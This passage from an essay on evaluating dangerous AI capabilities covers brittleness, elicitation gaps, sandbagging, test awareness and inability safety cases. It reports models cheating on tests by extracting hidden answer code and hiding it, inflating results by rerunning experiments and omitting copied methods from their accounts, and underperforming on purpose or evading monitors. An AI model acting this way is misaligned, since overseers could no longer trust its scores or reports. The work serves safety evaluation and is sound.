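A similar dispute about laboratory skill shows how the excuse can work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) complain that people often treat tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, as "a reassuring barrier" against biological attacks. They warn that biosecurity professionals "risk overrelying on lab inexperience as a security strategy". They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers both basic techniques that beginners can learn in weeks and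 expert judgment that takes years, though they accept that expert judgment is a real obstacle for novices.

Jia and colleagues describe a limitation of the user, whereas pattern-matching is supposed to be a limitation of the model. But people can cite either one to discount a worrying test score, and either can go out of date. Some people read the Active Site result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects us, but the later analysis traced part of the failure to mistakes that newer models don't make.

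The case for waiting to apply safeguards has some merit. The METR essay concludes that the Active Site trial still suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing scientists' legitimate questions. A developer whose model falls from 90 correct answers to 40 on fresh questions has a good reason to doubt the original score. But "it's only pattern-matching" becomes an excuse when the developer can't name any result that would change its mind. A developer making the claim in good faith could say in advance how well the model would have to do on new problems to make safeguards necessary.

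Under a behavioral definition, a company could still be tempted to delay safeguards until a trial shows statistically significant uplift. The Active Site trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. The METR essay recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since good ones take months to build. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Under a rule like that, a company that wants to avoid safeguards has to show that its model is not dangerous, and saying that the model only matches patterns would not be enough.

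## How much does brittleness reduce the danger?

A model is brittle if it does well on familiar cases and much worse when the cases change. The recall model is brittle, since it falls from 90 correct answers to 40 when the questions are new. A developer who points this out may be looking for an excuse, but may also be right that the model would give an attacker little help. How much it would help depends on how far the attacker's problems differ from those in the test and how badly a wrong answer would set the attacker back.

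### Why a score needs extrapolation

The best argument for caring about mechanism is that a test covers only a small sample of cases. An attacker's problems will differ from that sample, so a developer has to extrapolate from the test to real use. How well a model's success carries over to new problems depends on how it solves the ones in the test.

The rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give the same results when x is 1, 2 or 3, but when x is 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. Someone who had tried only the first three values couldn't tell which rule a machine was using. Trying them again wouldn't help, but reading the machine's program would. Similarly, someone who knows that a model relies on memorized cases knows something about its future behavior that its score doesn't show.

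But the tester could also try x = 4. A developer can test the recall model with 100 questions about improvised equipment, much as researchers altered mathematics problems to see how much success carried over. The developer can also weight the results by how often each kind of problem is likely to come up. Suppose the recall model gets 90 percent right on familiar problems and 40 percent on unfamiliar ones. If four-fifths of an attacker's problems are familiar, the model will get 80 percent right overall (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40). If only one-fifth are familiar, it will get 50 percent. The developer has to estimate the mix from its threat model but doesn't have to look inside the AI model.

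This reply works as long as testers can anticipate how real use will differ from their test. They can't write questions about a difference they haven't thought of, and they may be unable to test the most dangerous parts of a weapons project. Mechanistic evidence helps testers decide what to test. A developer that finds near-copies of its questions in the training data knows to write new questions as unlike them as possible, but it still has to test the model on those questions to measure how much its score drops.

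### How OpenAI checked for memorized attacks

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra in September 2026. It tested Astra on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model must build a working attack, given the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix that V8's developers made. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

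ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each flaw and awards full credit if any of them lets it run its own code, so a model can get a perfect score even if some of its attempts fail. A model that succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score, if the attempts were independent.

OpenAI worried about contamination partly because it saw how Astra got its score. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack on the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. This is a fairly pure case of recall. The same attack would work for a real attacker whose target was running old software, but it would fail against a browser that already had the fix.

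OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so the company needed to know what Astra could do without relying on attacks it remembered from training. All 20 flaws in OpenAI's new test became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it wrote much less text.

The worry about contamination was a question about mechanism, namely whether Astra was remembering attacks or working them out. OpenAI answered it well enough for its decision with a behavioral test, and didn't need to trace Astra's internal computations. But it relied on one fact about Astra's training, the cutoff date, to make sure the flaws were new to the model.

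Twenty flaws in one program is a small sample. A model that solved all 20 could still have a true success rate as low as about 86 percent, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Skill with V8 also might not carry over to other software, so OpenAI used several more tests of unfamiliar material. In one, models had to work out, without seeing the source code, what 19 privately written programs did. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2 percent and Sol 68.7 percent. In another, where all but one of the flaws were unknown to the public, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol into one.

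Irregular, a security lab, set 226 challenges using real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts got a stronger result when they had Astra attack a browser. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. When the experts asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, it did so in another 12 hours. Defenders gain little from an attack working only on an easier target if the model can repair it in less than half the time it took to write.

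A test with new questions can still contain clues to the answers. OpenAI retired a biology test based on unpublished data partly because some interim versions of its models had inferred from a label in the test's software that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI discovered this by reading the models' transcripts.

### A 20-step task

Suppose a model really is less reliable on unfamiliar ground. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from tests of any real model.

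People who hope that brittleness will keep a model safe are relying on something like the following effect. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and every step must succeed. In familiar settings, the model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, so its chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. In unfamiliar settings, it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, so its chance falls to 0.70^20, or about 0.08 percent. Reducing the success rate per step by about a quarter makes the whole attack roughly 450 times less likely to work.

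Now suppose the attacker can check each step before moving on and try it up to three times. All three attempts fail only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3^3), so each step succeeds 97.3 percent of the time and the whole attack succeeds about 58 percent of the time. That is higher than the model's success rate on familiar tasks with one attempt per step.

An attacker who can't check each step, but can tell at the end whether the attack worked, could run all 20 steps 1,000 times. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.70^20)^1000, or about 55 percent. This takes 20,000 step attempts, compared with at most 60 for the attacker who checks each step.

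| How the attacker works (illustrative) | Success per attempt at a step | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ground, one attempt | 95% | 36% |
| Unfamiliar ground, one attempt | 70% | 0.08% |
| Unfamiliar ground, up to three checked attempts per step | 70% | 58% |
| Unfamiliar ground, 1,000 unchecked attempts at the whole task | 70% | 55% |

All of these figures depend on attempts being independent, so that failing once doesn't make the model more likely to fail again. Real failures often cluster. If the model averages 70 percent because it always gets 14 of the 20 steps right and the other 6 wrong, no number of retries will finish the attack.

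According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5's results varied by task. Among software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, allowing three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to about 63 percent. If each attempt instead had an independent 50 percent chance of success on every task, three attempts would raise the rate to about 88 percent. An attacker can sometimes get past a repeated failure by rewording the request, switching to another model or doing the step themselves, so the benefit of retrying may lie between these two estimates.

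Knowing a model's mechanism could help predict whether retries will work. A model that depends on memorized cases will probably fail every time at a step it has no case for, while one that has a suitable method but applies it unreliably may well succeed on another attempt. But a developer can also find this out by running each test question several times, which is much easier than tracing the model's computations.

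### Software and laboratory work

In the 20-step example, the attacker's chances recover because failed attempts are only small setbacks or are easy to spot. Brittleness protects people only where errors are large setbacks or are hard to notice, so it gives much less protection in software than in a laboratory.

Someone developing an attack on a browser can install the same browser and try the attack in private. Each failure uses some computing time. If an attempt takes an hour, 50 machines can make 1,000 attempts in 20 hours. One person would need about 150 years to make 1,000 attempts at a laboratory project if each took eight weeks, the length of the Active Site trial.

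Laboratory results can also be hard to interpret. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that each biomedical test gives only part of the answer. Retrying loses most of its benefit when the attacker misses some failures. Suppose the attacker in the 20-step example notices only half of the failed steps and unknowingly builds on the rest. Each step then succeeds about 82 percent of the time, even with three attempts, and the chance of completing the attack drops from 58 percent to about 2 percent. Novices in the Active Site trial had this problem when they followed bad advice from models about materials.

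How much a failure sets an attacker back varies within both cybersecurity and biology. A failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders, who can fix the flaw and shut the attacker out. The attacker also can't always rehearse, because nobody can download a copy of a company's internal network. Some biological work, on the other hand, happens on a computer, where mistakes may be quick to find. A developer therefore has to consider the effect of a failure at each stage of its threat model. It shouldn't assume that brittleness reduces the danger as much when a model looks for browser flaws as when it guides laboratory work.

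### A training method the models had not seen

AI research falls between the two. The experiments run on computers, but they use expensive hardware, and random variation can make a useless idea look good.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their improvements with SDPO's.

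On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from rerunning experiments until one went well. When Owen and Bye allowed for this, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method reaches a target by luck in one run out of ten, ten runs have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one apparent success. Retrying helps an attacker who can recognize a real success, but here it produced false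 ones that researchers had to check the work to find.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye believe most of its score came from memorization. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper's result, and Fable 5 still fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

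Astra's result suggests that recall can raise a score on a test of invention. But Astra is also a more capable model than Sol, so memory may not explain the whole difference in their scores. The other results show that knowing about a method isn't enough to make it work. All these results concern one training method and a handful of models, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on other research problems.

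A threshold for automated AI research partly concerns a model's ability to find methods that nobody has published, and Astra's score would overstate that ability. The episode also shows that a developer that uses new questions to measure brittleness has to keep writing them, because a test that was new to one model may be in the next model's training data.

### Reliability on longer tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, which may be quite different from how long the model takes. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating their success rate to how long the tasks take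 people. It reads the 80 percent horizon off the same curve.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following estimates from METR's data file, which METR last updated in May 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | How many times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
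| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

An attacker who can easily retry and recognize success may need a model that succeeds only 50 percent of the time, or even less often. An attacker who gets a single attempt needs a success rate of at least 80 percent. Mythos Preview reaches 80 percent on tasks that take an expert 3 hours, and 50 percent on tasks that take 17 hours.

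These figures also give a rough check on the 20-step example. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). The measured gaps are all wider, probably because some short tasks are hard for a model for reasons unrelated to length. This fits GPT-5's results, since it always failed some tasks and always completed others. The estimates are very uncertain, though, and Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours.

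Any protection from this gap is likely to be temporary. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, and it currently estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubles about every 129 days. If growth continued at that rate, a newer model's 80 percent horizon would match an earlier model's 50 percent horizon after roughly 9 to 14 months, depending on which row of the table you start from.

The best models are now hard to place on this scale. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) also found that as models complete more of the tasks, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

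Cheating causes even larger differences. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. A success that depends on finding a hidden answer is extremely brittle, since real tasks seldom come with one.

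METR's original tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

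Results for individual models show the same pattern. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

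Poor judgment would hinder an attacker who had to decide whether an ambiguous laboratory result was worth another month of work. It would matter less to someone building an attack on a browser, who can run the attack to see whether it works.

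## What does it show when a model fails a test?

Suppose a new model gets only 30 answers right on the 100-question laboratory test, where 85 would be a warning sign. The model may be well below the threshold, or the testers may have used a poor prompt or stopped it too early, and someone else could get 90 correct answers from it next month.

A failed test shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompt, tools and computing time it was given. Success is easier to interpret, because a model that builds a working attack without copying the answer has shown that it can build one.

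### Where the elicitation gap comes from

Much of the elicitation gap comes from how testers set up the test. A vague prompt may not make clear what counts as an answer. A model with no search tool can't look up an unfamiliar chemical. A model that needs to write 30 million tokens to finish a task will fail if the testers cut it off at 2 million.

Models also stop before they have to. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that some Claude and GPT-5 agents quit PostTrainBench after two to four hours on average, although the test gives them ten hours to train another model and longer runs tend to score better. On another test, each task would cost hundreds of dollars in human labor, but the agents spent at most a few dollars per attempt.

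Refusals lower a score too, which is why Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training. Scoring errors can also lower it. METR found that the scoring code for one set of software tests had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests and tried to hide it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR can reasonably mark such a run as a failure, but that failure doesn't show that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly.

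Testers who only prompt a model will also miss what it could do after further training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this kind of gap. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better or picking the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique involved further training, that training typically used less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training.

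By this measure, testers who leave out a technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute see roughly the performance that a fifth of the compute would have produced. The estimates come from comparing other people's results on models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to today's gap.

Sandbagging differs from all of these because the model underperforms on purpose, so more time and better tools may not help.

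### The lower-bound rule

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people could later get the model to do, because people keep finding better techniques after a test is over. This applies even though OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could get from the model. It tests with the highest settings, the best available software for running the model as an agent, and a version that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it should also try further training, since attackers could do the same.

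*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". This is a serious problem for the rule, because a lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold but not that it hasn't.

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to add to the model's score an estimate of how much its testers missed. Suppose the threshold is 85, the model scores 60 on the laboratory test, and outsiders have never got more than 20 points above the company's own result with similar models. Then 80 is a reasonable ceiling, which is below the threshold. If the model scored 70, the ceiling would be 90, and the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra in early August.

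Setting an upper bound on a model's abilities also requires tasks that it can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper bound quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a bound from the tests alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared some further evidence. Harder tasks would have produced more failures, but METR would then have needed to know why the model failed.

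Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled the lower-bound idea mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale and estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they detect nothing within a distance d of the model's true level is e^(−rd), where r is the sensitivity.

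For example, suppose the threshold is at level 7, the model is at level 8, and r is 1. The tests will miss the crossing with probability e^(−1), or 37 percent. If r is 3, they will miss it only 5 percent of the time. But if nobody has written any tests for levels 7 to 8, they will always miss it, however good the easier tests are. This calculation is simplified, because real dangers don't all fall on one scale and contaminated tests can make a model appear to have abilities it lacks. It does show why developers tend to detect a crossing late, since the chance of detection rises as a model moves further past the threshold.

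### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose testers ask a model to build an attack 50 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. They can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than about 6 percent of the time, but they can't say that it never succeeds.

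That difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 5.8 percent per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has only a 0.25 percent chance of failing every time.

| Failures in a row during testing | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
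| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

A developer that wanted to keep the attacker's chance below 5 percent would need about 5,840 failed attempts and no successes. At 50 million tokens per attempt, the test would take about 290 billion tokens.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the testers try 50 different targets once each, the 6 percent limit applies to the average success rate across those targets. The model might succeed half the time against one of them and have failed its only try by chance, and an attacker who can choose a target will look for that one.

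Even large test suites leave a lot of sampling uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

These figures cover only sampling error for the model as the testers ran it. They don't show how it would do with a better prompt or more time. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On this evidence, a thousand attempts capped at 2.5 million tokens would all fail. The formula would then put the success rate below 0.3 percent, even though a single attempt with a larger budget might have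 succeeded.

### How large the measured gaps are

AISI has measured how much computing time affects models' performance on cybersecurity tests. Its main test suite consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The models solved about 8 percent of these only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80 percent time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

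AISI knows that its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens makes models look weaker. It says that without the cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The cap is useful for comparing models, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know how it performs with more tokens, because an attacker can pay for them.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks, with inference compute budgets well above usual. Some scores rose a lot and others hardly at all.

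| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

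The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because testers already use large budgets for those benchmarks. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased software scores by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a larger budget, even though the usual one is tiny. A low score there is therefore better evidence of a real limit, at least for this way of running the models.

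McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a success on the knowledge, mathematics and software tests if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. The larger gain is the better guide for software, where an attacker can check each attempt, and the smaller gain is the better guide for laboratory work.

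More elaborate tools don't always help. METR normally runs models in fairly simple software that lets them take actions and see the results. METR (2026) compared this software with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's products for programmers, and found no significant difference in time horizon for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

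These results make it hard to choose one standard correction for poor elicitation. A margin that was generous for HealthBench would be far too small for AISI's cybersecurity exercises, where all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. AISI had earlier found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. An evaluator can run a model at several budgets to see whether its score levels off. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not found the model's limit.

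### Missing or hidden

A larger budget helps a model that ran out of time but not one that lacks the ability, and it may not help one that is sandbagging. An incapable model and a sandbagging one can give exactly the same wrong answers, so knowing the mechanism matters more when interpreting a failure than a success.

The recall model scored 90, but its developer could write new questions that lowered its score to 40. Suppose the general model is sandbagging and also scores 40. In the terms of the conditional analysis, it didn't try, whereas the recall model tried and failed. New questions won't expose the sandbagging, because the general model can underperform on those too. A developer looking only at the two scores would conclude that the models have the same modest ability, although the general model could give an attacker 90 good answers.

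A similar ambiguity affects tests of whether models behave safely. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone for their user. They used 700 moments when the next tap could do harm, such as a request to pay for a subscription the user hadn't agreed to. AutoGLM 9B avoided the harmful action 90.5 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.6 percent. But Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0 percent of cases, and AutoGLM in only 19.0 percent. In most of the other cases, AutoGLM failed to do anything useful, for instance because it tapped the wrong part of the screen.

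AutoGLM could become harmful as soon as someone made it better at using a phone. Tang and colleagues could tell the two agents apart by their behavior because each screen offered both a safe and an unsafe action. A wrong answer to a laboratory question doesn't give testers that kind of evidence.

### Password-locked models

Researchers can study hidden abilities by creating models known to have them. For example, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

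Further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the model's full performance. Training on one task could also unlock other tasks, even those with different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples and could only score the model's own answers, rewarding the better answers still often worked.

A handful of solved problems can't teach a model much mathematics, so a large jump in its score after training on them suggests that it already had the ability. If the same jump took 100,000 examples, the training might have taught the model something new. This distinction is important to a developer that wants to know whether the original test was misleading, though it matters little if the concern is that someone could steal the model and do the training anyway.

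Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training was less reliable without good examples. Such examples may be unavailable for the most dangerous abilities, since people can't demonstrate something the model does better than any of them. Training by rewarding good answers also requires the model to produce some. If a model shows its ability only once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts will probably contain no success to reward.

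The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers added the password lock with a modest amount of training, so it isn't very surprising that a modest amount could remove it. A model that learned to underperform during its main training might be harder to unlock.

### Trying to catch sandbagging

AISI later ran a more adversarial version, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team had to identify those models, and could study the models' answers, examine their internals or train them further.

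The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Studying the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training was again the most effective way to recover the ability, and a single correct example was enough to restore full performance. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

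Taylor and colleagues therefore recommended that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's ability. This is sensible because a developer that can base its decision on the score after training doesn't have to decide whether the earlier score was dishonest. OpenAI's framework leaves room for this approach. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI says it should find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored.

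Neither study shows how often models sandbag without anyone training them to. For example, Astra's ability to underperform undetected appeared when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell or guess that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort results even without any intention to deceive. For example, a model that suspects it is in a safety test may refuse more often.

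Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, compared how often Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, refused harmful requests when its chain of thought did and didn't mention a test. They gave it 55 requests 500 times each, and the chain of thought mentioned a possible test in about a third of responses. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when its chain of thought mentioned no test, 42.6 percent when it described the request as a test of the model's abilities, such as following instructions, and 79.8 percent when it described the request as a test of the model's safety.

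Differences between the requests explain little of this gap. When Zhuang and Aranguri weighted each request equally, the refusal rate was still about 39 percent when the model didn't mention a test and 74 percent when it mentioned a suspected safety test. But they had chosen requests that made the model especially likely to mention testing, so the one-third figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Large differences in refusal rates could change the result of a capability evaluation. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions right when it answers them. It will score about 59 percent if it refuses 35 percent of the questions, but only 18 percent if it refuses 80 percent. Testers can avoid this by using a version that doesn't refuse, but they can't as easily correct for a model that performs below its ability when the questions look like a test.

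Testers also cannot rely on the model to mention its suspicions that it is being tested. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer such remarks, which Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, considered ambiguous because the model might be less aware of being tested or its awareness might have become less visible. At the same level of reasoning effort, Sol thought more often than its predecessor about how testers would grade it. The evidence does not establish Forkast's conclusion that Sol has learned to hide its awareness. A model can think about grading without intending to hide anything, and in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests Sol tried to work out what the test was for and got it wrong.

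A low score is less trustworthy if the model can recognize when it is being tested. It is hard to say how much less, because this awareness can also raise a score. A model may try harder when it infers that it is being tested than it would for an ordinary user.

### What looking inside adds

Further training and larger budgets are behavioral methods, since the tester judges the results by what the model does afterward. Mechanistic evidence could help where these methods fall short, for instance when nobody can supply a good example of the task. It might show that a model had worked out the right answer before giving a wrong one.

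One simple method of detecting sandbagging is to add random noise to a model's weights, which normally makes the model perform worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise could make a sandbagging model perform better, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance more than the ability. Such an improvement is hard to explain if the ability was never there. A lack of improvement shows much less, because the noise may have damaged both the ability and the underperformance.

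Researchers have also tried to stop models from detecting that they are being tested by steering them, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic has used steering in its safety testing. If a model scores higher when steering makes it less likely to detect the test, its earlier score was probably too low.

Zhuang and Aranguri found that steering Qwen3-32B away from thinking about tests had uneven effects. The share of responses that mentioned only a test of the model's abilities fell from 29 to 19 percent, while the share that mentioned only a test of its safety fell from 44 to 38 percent, with wide margins of error. A developer could therefore report that it had greatly reduced evaluation awareness while leaving much of the awareness of safety tests, the kind that goes with refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite a study in which steering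 with unrelated patterns worked as well as steering with patterns designed to suppress awareness. If that result holds, a change in behavior after steering doesn't show that the researchers had found the model's awareness of tests.

The second team in AISI's game had access to the models' internals and still couldn't reliably identify which ones were sandbagging. Even a fairly good detector would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 1 model in 20 sandbags, and a detector catches 80 percent of those models but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. Only about 30 percent of the models it flags will be sandbagging. About 1 percent of the models it clears will also be sandbagging, down from 5 percent of all models before the check.

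That reduction would be useful if the detector's error rates were accurate, but researchers measure those rates on models they trained to underperform. A model that learned to underperform without anyone intending it might differ internally, and the detector could miss it much more often.

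## Can a safety case rest on behavioral tests alone?

A developer that can't be sure of catching sandbagging still has to decide whether to use or release a model, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability argument, and its main evidence is usually a set of tests the model failed.

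### The steps of an inability argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument, in which a developer claims that a system is acceptably safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer therefore doesn't have to show that the model has good goals or that its users have good intentions. Buhl and colleagues break the claim into several red lines, each a dangerous capability, and look for evidence that the system crosses none of them. They did not claim that such a case would be enough even for the systems of 2024.

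*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out the steps of a safety case for cyberattack risk. The developer begins with risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI model to do harm. It uses these to derive proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of a real attack. It then decides how to test the model on these tasks and connects the results to the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk.

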